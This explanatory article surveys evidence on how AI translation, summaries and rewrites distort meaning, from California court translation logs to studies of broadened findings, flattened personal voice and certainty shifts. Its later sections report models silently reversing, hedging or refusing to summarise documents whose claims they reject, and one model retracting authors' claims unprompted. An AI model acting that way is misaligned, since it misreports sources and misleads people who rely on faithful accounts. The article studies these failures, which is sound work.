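Machine translation can reverse a statement or weaken a promise when a small word is lost or misread. A Punjabi speaker's "I do not have so much money" came out as "I have so much money", though the log shows "I have no money" about half a minute later. Another user, asked to bring in a licence, typed "Si voy a tramitarla", meaning "Yes, I'm going to apply for it." The Spanish for "yes" is "sí", but people often omit the accent when typing, and "si" means "if", so the clerk received "If I am going to process it."

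Machine translation distorts politeness for similar reasons. One user began a request with "Sí la verdad quería modificar", roughly "Yes, actually, I wanted to change". "La verdad" literally means "the truth", but here it softens the request, as does the past tense of "wanted". The app produced "Yes the truth wanted to modify." When it translated a clerk's English into Spanish, the app had to choose between a familiar and a formal word for "you", a distinction English doesn't make. It switched between them, sometimes within a single message, so the clerk sounded respectful in one sentence and overfamiliar in the next.

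Machine translation could accidentally soften an insult. A frustrated clerk told one user, "Because you don't make sense." The Spanish, "Porque no tiene sentido", would normally mean "because it doesn't make sense", so the user could easily have missed that the remark was personal. Translation could also make a clerk sound bizarre. After someone asked a price, the speech recogniser produced garbled text ending "I'm not really too sure like hot", which the translation program turned into Spanish meaning "I'm not very sure that it's sexy." The words may have come from a nearby conversation, since staff had complained that the microphone picked these up.

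Speech recognisers sometimes write words when nobody is speaking. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's widely used Whisper recogniser in *Careless Whisper* and found that about 1% of its transcriptions contained entire phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The problem was more common in recordings with longer silences. Whisper generates text one piece at a time, much as a language model does, and can keep producing plausible words when the audio provides little information. A translation program cannot distinguish these words from what the speaker actually said.

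### Why some languages fare worse

Translation programs learn from examples, and they have fewer examples in languages that people seldom write online. Spulak cites a 2021 study of hospital discharge instructions in which Google Translate's accuracy was 94% for Spanish, 90% for Tagalog, 83% for Korean, 82% for Chinese, 68% for Farsi and 55% for Armenian.

Even at the highest of these rates, a conversation could easily contain mistakes. If each sentence independently had a 94% chance of being right, the chance of ten in a row being right would be about 54%. At 55% per sentence, it would be about 0.25%.

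Speech is harder to translate than text because a recogniser needs recordings of each accent and dialect as well as written text. Spulak found that a help page for one Microsoft speech service listed only two of 23 national forms of Spanish, those of Spain and Mexico. The California logs contain a Lao message translated as "I want to eat my knees". The Lao words for "knee" and "rice" differ only in tone, and "eat rice" is an everyday way to say "have a meal", so the recogniser probably got one tone wrong.

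Much of this evidence is from 2021 and 2022, and translation programs have improved a lot since then. Google announced in December 2025 that it was bringing its Gemini language models into Google Translate, so the older accuracy figures don't describe the current product. A model that is given the whole conversation and told it takes place at a court counter is much more likely to recognise "diguay" or "no contest".

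More context doesn't prevent every translation error. If nobody has mentioned who the restraining order is against, even an excellent model has to guess the pronoun or ask. Legal writing can also remain difficult to translate. A 2025 study that Spulak cites found that imprecise terms and poorly handled long sentences in ChatGPT's Arabic translations of legal documents made it unclear who was responsible for what.

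### What the California evidence can support

The advocates chose their examples to show failures, so we can't estimate from the logs how often the app went wrong. The logs also contain text without audio, so the correct version of a garbled message is sometimes a guess. They do include serious errors in conversations about fines, licences and restraining orders, and some of those errors went uncorrected.

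Court staff's ratings of the app's translation quality aren't very informative. The median in 18 survey responses attached to the letter was 7.5, apparently out of 10, but one of the two perfect scores came from a clerks' counter that had not yet used the app, and the lowest score, 1, came from a court where the tablets were sitting unused. Eight respondents, including the one at that counter, said they had needed a human interpreter for a legal question.

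Staff who speak only English can judge a translation into Vietnamese only by how the other person reacts. Spulak describes a pilot project at an unnamed court in which the translation program routinely translated "court" as a place for playing sports. Members of the public were confused, and the staff didn't know why.

Spulak's guide, which the National Center for State Courts published in 2025, advises courts never to use machine translation in a courtroom or to explain law or procedure. It accepts machine translation for brief exchanges elsewhere, such as telling someone where the bathroom is, finding out what kind of help they need, or referring them to another service. Even directions can be risky if a mistake would send someone to the wrong courtroom. Staff need to notice when a simple exchange becomes complicated, and courts should keep records so that people can complain about errors.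 The guide allows machine translation of documents if a professional legal translator corrects the draft.

The reasons are mostly uneven accuracy across languages, guesses about missing information, and poor recognition of accented or quiet speech. Spulak adds that free services may reuse confidential material, and that federally funded courts must give people with limited English the same information as everyone else.

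People often used California's app beyond those limits, although many of the published conversations predate the guide by several years. Clerks used it to discuss pleas, fines and restraining orders. One survey respondent reported using it in the courtroom as a last resort. According to California Rural Legal Assistance, the National Center presented its own survey of the app to a Judicial Council subcommittee in June 2025. The Center had found the app unsuitable for complex interactions, and only Spanish conversations had been reviewed.

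The Judicial Council of California's *Development of Training for Courts on Use of Machine Translation Tools* (2024) shows that by April 2024, about four years after the app's launch, the council had begun looking for a contractor to train courts in these tools. The service ended on April 24, 2026, according to a California Courts notice on the app's website.

In October, the council responded to the advocates by cancelling a plan to introduce AI translation at court counters across the state, pending a review of accuracy and efficiency (Sleap, 2026, *Plan to expand AI translation at courthouses halted after advocates find fault*). San Diego's court told Sleap that it had used the old app only about once a month in one office and clerks preferred a telephone translation service. The app had trouble with people who spoke quickly.

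### A search and an asylum claim

Police have used machine translation where the choice of one verb can determine the outcome of a case. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver, "Can I search the car?" The program produced "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is literally closer to "Can I find the car?" because "buscar" means to look for something. Spanish has another verb, "registrar", for searching a vehicle. The driver seemed to agree, and the trooper found drugs.

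A federal judge ruled that the prosecution couldn't use the drugs as evidence, because the driver's answer to such an unclear question didn't amount to valid consent. The government argued that the trooper had relied on the program in good faith. The judge thought relying on it might be reasonable for basic questions, such as where the driver was going, but not for getting someone to give up a constitutional right. Spulak's guide later made much the same distinction for courts.

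Consent is particularly hard for an intermediary to handle because a "yes" is useful only if both people understand the question the same way. A human interpreter might also have chosen the wrong verb, but could have noticed the driver's confusion and rephrased.

Asylum applicants have had similar problems with written statements. In 2023 the news site Rest of World described a Pashto speaker from Afghanistan who had said in interviews that she went through an event alone. A machine translation of her written statement had changed "I" to "we", and a US court rejected her claim over the apparent contradiction. Later that year, in a *Guardian* article that Spulak cites, the organisation Respond Crisis Translation estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of its Afghan asylum cases. It also reported serious problems with Haitian Creole. People often turn to such groups after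 something has gone wrong, so 40% is probably higher than the rate among all Afghan applicants. The estimate also predates recent improvements in translation.

### When a summary comes last

A person reading "Sting the judge to reduce a fever" can at least tell that something is wrong, but a summary can hide the error. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, followed telephone conversations through speech recognition, translation and summarising to measure what reached the reader.

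The calls, mostly about ten minutes long, were in Arabic, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish. The researchers used Whisper to transcribe them, a program called NLLB to translate them into English, and GPT-4o to write 200-word summaries. For comparison, GPT-4o also summarised a human translation of each call and a machine translation of an accurate transcript. Coverage is the share of a conversation's most important facts that appear in its summary. GPT-4o picked those facts from the human translation, and a separate program checked whether the summary supported them.

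| Language | Recognition errors per 100 words | Coverage, human translation | Coverage, machine translation | Coverage, machine recognition and translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 50 | 28% | 22% | 17% |
| Mandarin | 34 | 40% | 36% | 35% |
| Russian | 34 | 50% | 43% | 37% |
| Spanish | 23 | 40% | 34% | 28% |

When machines did both the speech recognition and the translation, coverage fell by 13% of its starting value for Mandarin and by 40% for Arabic. Sung and colleagues describe coverage as "nearly cut in half", which overstates their averages. The number of recognition errors doesn't fully predict the loss. Spanish had the fewest errors but lost more coverage than Mandarin, perhaps because some words matter more than others.

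GPT-4o's summaries became vaguer as their input got worse, tending toward general statements that were still true, such as that the speakers discussed family news. A reader of these well-written summaries would have no reason to suspect that half the words in the transcript might have been wrong.

Some details changed in ways that could matter a great deal in a legal case. In one Spanish call, a man named Carlos drove the speaker to visit relatives, and nobody gave him anything while he was there. The summary of the human translation said that Carlos "received no assistance". After machine translation, the summary said he was "not receiving much attention". After machine speech recognition and translation, it mentioned the "lack of interest shown by Carlos", as if he were the one who didn't care. In the same call, Ernesto had already bought a car, but the last summary described him as "planning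 to purchase" one.

Even with both machine steps, the study's checking program found support in the original conversation for at least 91% of the facts in the summaries. But in a separate test with human labels, the program accepted about 60% of the statements that a conversation did not support, so the true share of accurate facts could be noticeably lower. The program's mistakes often involved changed tenses or confusion about who did what, like the errors about Ernesto and Carlos.

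Even good input could lead to a bad summary. In an Arabic call, a speaker had decided to stop swimming lessons for the summer, explaining that she went "to swim with these Muslim sisters". A small DeepSeek model, given the human translation, wrote that the lessons had stopped "due to religious reasons". Sung and colleagues also found that GPT-4o made the fewest unsupported claims, while the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 kept more of the important facts but invented more. These models are now old, so the size of the losses may have changed, but a newer summariser usually can't restore what an earlier step has lost.

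### When there is no interpreter

The usual argument for machine translation is that many people would otherwise have no help. California has nearly 6.4 million residents with limited English, according to the American Translators Association's *Judicial Council to Continue Efforts to Improve the Availability of Court Interpreters* (2025). A proposed Wisconsin law would let county courts use AI alongside or instead of human interpreters, even in criminal cases. Government Technology's *Bill Would Allow AI-Assisted Translation in Wis. Courtrooms* links the proposal to the rising cost of interpreters and growing demand for them.

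The advocates' own letter contains some of the best evidence for this argument. A Los Angeles judge held a Spanish-speaking tenant's eviction hearing without waiting for the interpreter, and the tenant learned what had happened only afterwards. In another case, the court asked a Cantonese-speaking tenant's lawyer to interpret, even though the two had no common language. Several courts tell people to bring a friend or relative to interpret. A relative may not know the legal terms or may have a stake in the outcome, and nobody records what they leave out. A flawed program with a written record could well be an improvement on these arrangements.

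One clerk described the California app as a relief for bilingual colleagues, and another valued being able to communicate with people the court couldn't otherwise have helped. But ten of the 18 survey respondents also used a telephone interpreting line, and some preferred it because it was faster or more accurate. Where a court can reach a qualified interpreter by phone, the shortage of interpreters is a weak reason to accept a worse translation.

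The case for machine translation is stronger for written material, because someone can check the translation before anyone relies on it. The National Center for State Courts' *Navigating AI in court translation* describes how Orange County's court has adapted Microsoft's translation software for its own documents, beginning with Spanish and Vietnamese, and hired certified translators and interpreters for the project. This approach doesn't help someone at a counter with an urgent question, and it depends on qualified people who know the language.

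That is hardest to arrange for languages such as Mixteco, an indigenous language of Mexico. Santa Barbara's self-help centre tells Mixteco speakers to bring their own interpreters. These speakers have more to gain from a working translation program than Spanish speakers do, but a language with few interpreters often has little text or recorded speech for training such a program.

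## In which direction do AI summaries and rewrites shift meaning?

The translation errors in California's court logs had little in common. One turned a debtor into a creditor, and another turned a fine into a fever. When language models summarise or rewrite a text in its own language, more of their errors shift the meaning in the same direction. Summaries tend to make research findings sound broader, and rewrites tend to make personal writing more formal and less personal. Most models also make claims sound more certain, although some recent OpenAI models often make them sound less certain.

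Errors that lean one way do more harm than random ones when someone draws conclusions from many statements. Suppose a model rewrites 400 public comments, and a council officer then scores how certain each one sounds, from 0 (very doubtful) to 10 (completely certain). If the rewriting shifts each score up or down at random, typically by 2 points, the errors mostly cancel and the average is off by about 2/√400, or 0.1. If it raises every score by 1 point, the average is 1 point too high, however many comments the officer reads.

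Real shifts are usually uneven, whereas a shift of exactly 1 point for everybody would at least keep the comments in the same order. If a model moves every score halfway towards 5, a hesitant comment at 2 moves to 3.5 and a confident one at 8 moves to 6.5, which halves the difference between the two writers. If only some people use a model, the shifts it introduces will look like a difference between those people and everyone else.

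### Findings that grow broader

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether models keep a study's conclusions within the limits its authors set. Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. The study counted a conclusion as broad if it described whole categories of people without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective"), reported results in the present tense, or recommended a course of action.

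One abstract reported that a procedure to restore blood flow to a threatened limb "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional options. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for such patients, which sounds like advice to use it.

The table shows how six of the newer models summarized 100 medical abstracts when given no other instructions. Twenty of the abstracts already had a broad conclusion.

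| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion | Broadened a restricted conclusion | Narrowed a broad conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 | 2 |

Part of the imbalance arises because the abstracts had 80 restricted conclusions that the models could broaden and only 20 broad ones they could narrow. Even allowing for this, Llama broadened 89% of the restricted conclusions and narrowed 10% of the broad ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 18% and narrowed 15%. Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that none of the Claude models differed significantly from the originals. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had twice as many broad conclusions as the abstracts, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that its summaries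 preserve the scope of the originals.

Most models drew broad conclusions more often when asked for accuracy. Telling DeepSeek not to introduce inaccuracies raised the number of its summaries with a broad conclusion from 46 to 87. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 31 to 24.

The measure is so strict that a summary that changes "was associated" to "is associated" counts as broader, though many readers would see no difference. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are sometimes justified. They checked only whether a summary went further than the original text, not whether the evidence supported the claim.

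They also compared three of the models with doctors who summarise new research for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The doctors' summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the doctors'. The abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" makes the difference sound larger than it is. If 20% of the doctors' summaries had a broad conclusion, for instance, about 55% of the models' summaries would, not 97%.

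Human summaries also ranked above those from stronger models. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 on sources ranging from very long documents to European legal texts in 24 languages. Readers who didn't know who wrote each summary ranked the human one higher 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and type of source.

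The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness on five-point scales. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored slightly higher for coherence, so a reader who judges a summary by how well it reads could prefer the less faithful one. All five models used simpler sentences and a less varied vocabulary than the human writers, and followed the order of the source more closely.

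The evidence that summaries present medical treatments too favourably is weaker. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise clinical trials, and one annotator scored a sample of 51. Williams reported that the models tended to present results favourably, but the average score for balance was 2.71 out of 3. Claims that the trial record didn't support were a much bigger problem, with an average score of 1.55.

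### Essays that change position

People often ask a model to improve their writing before someone else reads it. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had the model write little or none of their text, and the other 27 were heavy users.

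GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the people writing alone had stayed neutral, about 51% of the heavy users would have. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who wrote alone.

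The researchers infer that the model's essays failed to convey what users really thought, but the experiment can't establish that. They randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. The questionnaires, as the researchers describe them, covered attitudes to language models, creativity and writing preferences, so there is no record of participants' earlier opinions about money to compare with their essays.

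A second part of the study avoids this problem because the writers had already taken a position. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays about self-driving cars, received feedback from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Some prompts asked for general improvement, and others only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

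One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The edit reverses the comparison, drops "perhaps" and makes the objection a matter of timing. It also makes the argument contradictory, since the student now seems to think the benefits at least match the drawbacks but still opposes the cars.

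The researchers converted each version of the essays into a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, into an area where no student's essay lay. Even prompts for minimal or grammar edits produced large moves.

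Word counts give some idea of what changed, which these distances don't show. When asked for minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. From reading the edits, the researchers concluded that the models tended to make essays more neutral about self-driving cars or more favourable to them. Some changes may have followed the expert's feedback, which the models were given even when the prompt asked only for grammar edits. The feedback probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because emotional language shifted more without it.

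Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A detection program had classified 21% of the conference's 75,000 reviews as AI-generated, although the rules forbade AI-generated reviews. The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI review, so differences in paper quality can't explain the results.

The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The researchers call this gap "a full point" in their abstract, but the difference between these averages is 0.3. AI reviews were also 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work, while human reviews were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity.

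Reviewers who break the rules may be more lenient or less careful than others, and nobody knows what they thought of the papers before they used a model. The comparison therefore can't show that a model changed a particular reviewer's verdict. It does show a problem for a recipient who compares many statements, because a paper's average score depended partly on how many of its reviewers had used AI, a factor unrelated to the paper.

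### Personal stories in a common voice

*Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) examined testimony, in which people recount what happened to them, rather than opinion essays. It used 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, from oral histories, written recollections and online posts. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, producing 2,700 rewrites. The prompts were to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to simply rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone".

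Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style. When the prompt simply asked for improvement, each feature moved in the same direction in all three models. Contractions such as "can't" fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while a measure of vocabulary variety rose by 53%. Dashes appeared in 26% of the original stories and 72% of the rewrites.

On separate measures of how narrators present events, the rewrites had fewer words such as "because" and "therefore", more abstract nouns such as "realization", and more phrases of hindsight such as "looking back". Each of these changes was about half a standard deviation, which is a moderate effect. They would matter to someone assessing testimony. If a rewrite removes a "because", the person may seem to have given no reason for acting, and if it adds hindsight, they may seem to have understood more at the time than they did.

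Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the 13 style changes by only 32%. The instruction limited what the models added more than what they removed. It cut the rise in emotional words by more than half, but the loss of first-person pronouns by only about 10% to 15%. Words such as "because" still became less frequent.

The instruction to preserve the voice sometimes led Claude to invent more. One person described seeing that a stranger online had changed their name to "disgusting trash", and said "I became worried". Claude wrote "Something inside me shifted" and set the scene "one evening", though the original sentence gives no time of day. An added detail like this is harmless in a personal essay, but in an asylum interview the applicant could later contradict it.

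The rewrites were also more alike than the originals. Claude reduced the variation between stories on 78% of 58 style measures. Contractions fell sharply in the oral histories but rose slightly in recollections that were already formal, so the models moved both towards the same middle register. Oral histories changed the most overall, and testimony may be especially vulnerable to such changes because it is also transcribed speech.

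### Is the change only one of style?

Van Nuenen thinks the models mostly changed form rather than content. A program that scores similarity in meaning gave the rewrites averages between 0.84 and 0.90 when compared with the originals. A perfect match scores 1, and random pairs of stories score 0.22. But such a score can stay high when a few words reverse a claim, as they did in the essay about self-driving cars.

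*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) offers better support for the objection. The researchers had a language model rewrite claims from scientific papers, then asked 11 other models whether a table or figure supported each claim. Rewrites that corrected grammar or improved fluency made little difference to the answers. Human annotators judged that 81.8% of a sample of 282 altered claims kept the original meaning.

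That sample didn't include the grammar and fluency rewrites. Some of its claims had only one inserted word, and others came from prompts for a more cautious tone or for wording that would impress reviewers. Only 74.5% of the claims reworded to impress reviewers kept their meaning, although the prompt included an instruction to preserve it. Polishing a single sentence therefore seems fairly safe, but the risk grows when the user asks for a different tone.

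A change of style can also hide a change of meaning. In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) changed one word in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always", and asked four models whether the meaning had stayed the same. The share of passages they wrongly approved rose by 23 to 60 percentage points when one of the four, Gemma 4 31B, had first reworded everything except the altered sentence. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Flash called the change a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" and approved the passage anyway.

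Some changes in style are trivial, such as an extra comma, but others affect how the recipient sees the speaker, as hesitations and hedges did in the Durham experiments. "Perhaps" and "because" belong to style in van Nuenen's sense, but the principal also uses them to express how sure they are and to give their reasons.

### Do newer models lean the same way?

Several of the models in these studies were small, and all the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now out of date. But Van Nuenen and Liu and colleagues used leading models from early 2026, so the problem isn't confined to weak ones. Belem and colleagues compared models of different sizes. They asked each model to rewrite scientific findings as *The New York Times* might report them, and counted how often the result sounded more or less certain than the original.

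| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (large) | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 nano (small) | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 (large) | 15% | 31% |

The larger Claude model changed the certainty of claims less often than the smaller one, but still did so in more than half of its rewrites. GPT-5.4 was no more faithful overall than its smallest version, and it tended to err in the opposite direction, weakening claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. The direction also depended on the subject. When GPT-5.4 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 16% became more certain and 3% became less certain.

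GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model from late 2026, goes further in weakening what authors write. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) compared how 12 models rewrote paragraphs from research papers. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.2 onwards softened clearly more of the authors' claims than earlier versions had, and GPT-6 Astra softened the most. In about 40% of the paragraphs analysing results, it retracted at least one of the authors' claims. The other models almost never did this, and Claude and DeepSeek added almost no qualifications unwarranted by the evidence.

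Caution of this kind is also unfaithful, though it may look safer than exaggeration, because it makes an author who had good grounds for a firm conclusion appear to doubt it. Since models err in different directions, no single correction will work for all of them. A recipient who reads everything as slightly overstated would be right about roughly half of Gemini's rewrites of scientific findings and wrong about many of Astra's. If two companies write equally confident reports for a regulator, and Gemini rewrites one and Astra the other, the regulator may see a difference in confidence that comes entirely from the rewriting.

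An explicit instruction does more to balance the direction of the errors than to reduce their number. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, rewrites became more certain about as often as they became less certain. But the level of certainty still changed in about 40% of rewrites. This balance helps someone averaging many statements, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but it does little for a person whose "maybe" was removed.

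These percentages rely on the model GPT-5.4 mini to judge which of two texts sounds more certain. Human annotators often disagreed with one another on this task, and the model matched their average opinion better than a typical annotator did. Its judgments are therefore reasonable evidence of the overall direction of the shift, but a poor guide to any one sentence.

### Do people distort less?

Models may have learned some of these habits from people. Journalists often overstate scientific findings, in many cases by repeating someone else's exaggeration. In a 2014 study of health news that Kaliutau cites, 81% of news stories overstated a causal claim when the university's press release had done so, compared with 18% when the release had not.

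By Belem and colleagues' measure, 23.9% of human-written news about the same scientific findings differed in certainty from the original, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' news-style rewrites. The comparison is rough because the journalists had other information and aims, but its result is consistent with those using *NEJM Journal Watch* and the human summaries that Liu and colleagues collected.

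Those comparisons mostly involve skilled writers. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that people in university press offices or marketing departments have stronger reasons to exaggerate than doctors writing for other doctors. A model could easily be more faithful than a hurried official or a relative who wants to help.

The larger difference is that a popular model makes the same kinds of changes in every conversation. The court interpreters whom Hale recorded had different habits, so some of their changes would offset one another across many cases. Switching to a competitor's model may not help, since van Nuenen found that models from three companies changed all 13 features of style in the same direction.

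### When models rewrite each other

When a text passes through several models, much of the distortion seems to happen early. Belem and colleagues found this pattern when they had models repeatedly paraphrase scientific findings, except in the radiology sentences.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) built chains of 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of Gemini 3.0 Flash received the previous message and an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. The researchers marked 26 details in one starting text, a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. On average, 8.8 of those details remained after the last step, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps.

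Some kinds of detail disappeared sooner than others. The name of the city survived in every chain, but half of the hedges were gone after one step, and direct quotations and percentages lasted little longer. An early draft of a council report, two or three steps from the public's comments, could therefore name the right place and project but no longer show who doubted what.

Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, each with a different degree of certainty. The most hesitant called the effect on weight "speculative", and the most confident called it a "biological certainty". Their assertiveness scores initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, the cautious versions had become more assertive and the confident ones less so, with all of them scoring around 4.4. The gap between the highest and lowest scores had shrunk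 from 4.8 points to 0.6.

This is the same pull towards a middle value as in the council example, but much stronger. It is consistent with the finding that most models raise certainty, because a hesitant text has to become more certain to reach the middle. The exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The researchers used one model and asked it to select the important parts, which encourages omissions, and few real messages pass through 100 models.

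Translation chains can keep changing the facts for longer, as they did with the story of the fined lorry driver. Mohamed and colleagues found that the damage depended on how similar the intermediate languages were to the original and how much text in those languages the model was trained on.

Extra steps don't restore details that earlier ones removed. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to rewrite the final library message for a human reader, the average number of surviving details barely changed. They also gave people either the original texts or the versions from the end of the chains. Readers of the final versions remembered fewer facts correctly and saw less balance between viewpoints, but they rated the text as more credible.

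## Do models alter statements they take to be false or harmful?

Models shift tone and certainty whether or not the source is right, but they also change some statements because of what those statements claim. If a document says that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs, a model trained on the opposite medical advice may weaken the claim, correct it or report the reverse. Here, a model "takes" a statement to be false if the statement conflicts with the model's usual answer to a direct question.

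In these cases, the model suppresses or alters a statement that is in the source. Invention is a different error, in which the model adds something, as when a summary of the article about Zac Goldsmith supplied a year that the article lacked. Ordinary tests of summaries rarely catch such suppression or alteration, because they use texts such as news reports that contain little a model would treat as false or harmful.

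In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues call this problem alignment-induced unfaithfulness. Alignment is the training that makes a model helpful and discourages it from causing harm. To measure the problem, they built FaithConflict, a set of paired documents.

### One document, two claims

Each of the 940 pairs consists of two copies of a template that announces the result of a large study by many institutions. The templates average 264 words. One copy contains a claim that models generally accept, such as "The Earth orbits around the Sun", and the other contains a conflicting claim, such as "The Sun orbits around the Earth". The copies are otherwise identical, so if a model reports only one of them faithfully, the claim is almost certainly the reason. The claims cover health and science misinformation, prejudice against social groups, plain facts, mathematics, and contested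 moral, political and scientific questions.

Twenty-two models, counting versions saved at different stages of training, each summarised every document in one sentence. Another model, Qwen 2.5 32B, compared each summary with its source and classified it as one of eight behaviours. The table illustrates these behaviours with made-up summaries of a document in which a study "confirmed" that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs.

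| Behaviour | Example | Counts as faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | "A study confirmed that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs." | Yes |
| Open disclaimer | The same sentence, then a separate note: "[This contradicts medical advice.]" | Yes |
| Hedging | "A study claims that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
| Editorial label | "A study falsely concluded that babies sleep most safely on their stomachs." | No |
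| Added correction | "A study confirmed that stomach sleeping is safest. However, babies should sleep on their backs." | No |
| Reframing | "This appears to be a fictional study about infant sleep." | No |
| Refusal | "I can't summarise this document." | No |
| Silent reversal | "A study confirmed that babies sleep most safely on their backs." | No |

The main measure is the difference between two rates:

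faithfulness gap = % reported faithfully when the claim agrees with the model − % reported faithfully when it conflicts

Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 99.0% of the agreeable documents faithfully and 66.7% of the conflicting ones, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. In 311 pairs it reported only the agreeable version faithfully, and in 7 pairs only the conflicting one.

### Every model had a gap

Claude had the largest gap. The smallest, 3.8 points, was for an early version of the open model Tulu 3 8B, taken before preference training and trained without safety examples. The table shows finished models, with two variations on the request that are discussed below.

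| Model | Gap, plain request | Gap, reasoning first | Conflicting documents reported faithfully, plain request | Same, when told to report only what the document states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 | 12.4 | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.1 | 40.7 | 69.6% | 86.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7 | 11.2 | 86.7% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.5 | 16.6 | 85.0% | 93.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 23.2 | 22.0 | 73.2% | 68.0% |
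| Tulu 3 70B | 31.4 | 26.5 | 65.2% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.8 | 24.7 | 83.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 21.1 | 78.6% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 32.1 | 66.7% | 75.5% |

Within each family, the larger finished model had the larger gap. Zahraei and colleagues overstate this pattern when they sum it up as "The Better the Model, the Worse the Faithfulness", because DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than Llama 3.1 70B but has a smaller gap. Before preference training, Tulu's 70B version also had a slightly smaller gap than its 8B version.

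The single figure also combines failures that affect a recipient differently. On the topics most likely to trigger safety training (misinformation and prejudice), Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of the conflicting documents and silently reversed 1.3%, while GPT-4o refused 1.3% and reversed 14.5%. Across all topics, refusals made up more than half of Claude's failures. In one case, a document claimed that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, and GPT-4o wrote that the study had found "no evidence" of such harm. Someone who gets a refusal knows to open the document, but a reader of GPT-4o's summary would believe that the study had found the opposite of what the document reported.

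### How training widens the gap

Tulu 3 first learned to imitate good example answers, then went through preference training, which makes the answer marked as better in each pair more likely relative to the other. For Tulu 3 70B, the gap was 4.2 points after the imitation stage and 31.2 after preference training. The gap also at least doubled in the three other models the researchers followed through these stages.

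They suggest that the grading penalizes repeating a harmful claim more than misreporting a document. If a faithful summary of a racist document is rated below one that leaves out the racist claim, the model learns to leave out such claims even when that misreports the document.

Preference training also made Tulu's failures harder to notice. After the imitation stage, the 70B version hedged 3.5% of the conflicting documents across all topics and silently reversed 2.8%. After preference training, it hedged 3.6% and reversed 23.9%, so reversal overtook hedging as the most common failure. On misinformation and prejudice, reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

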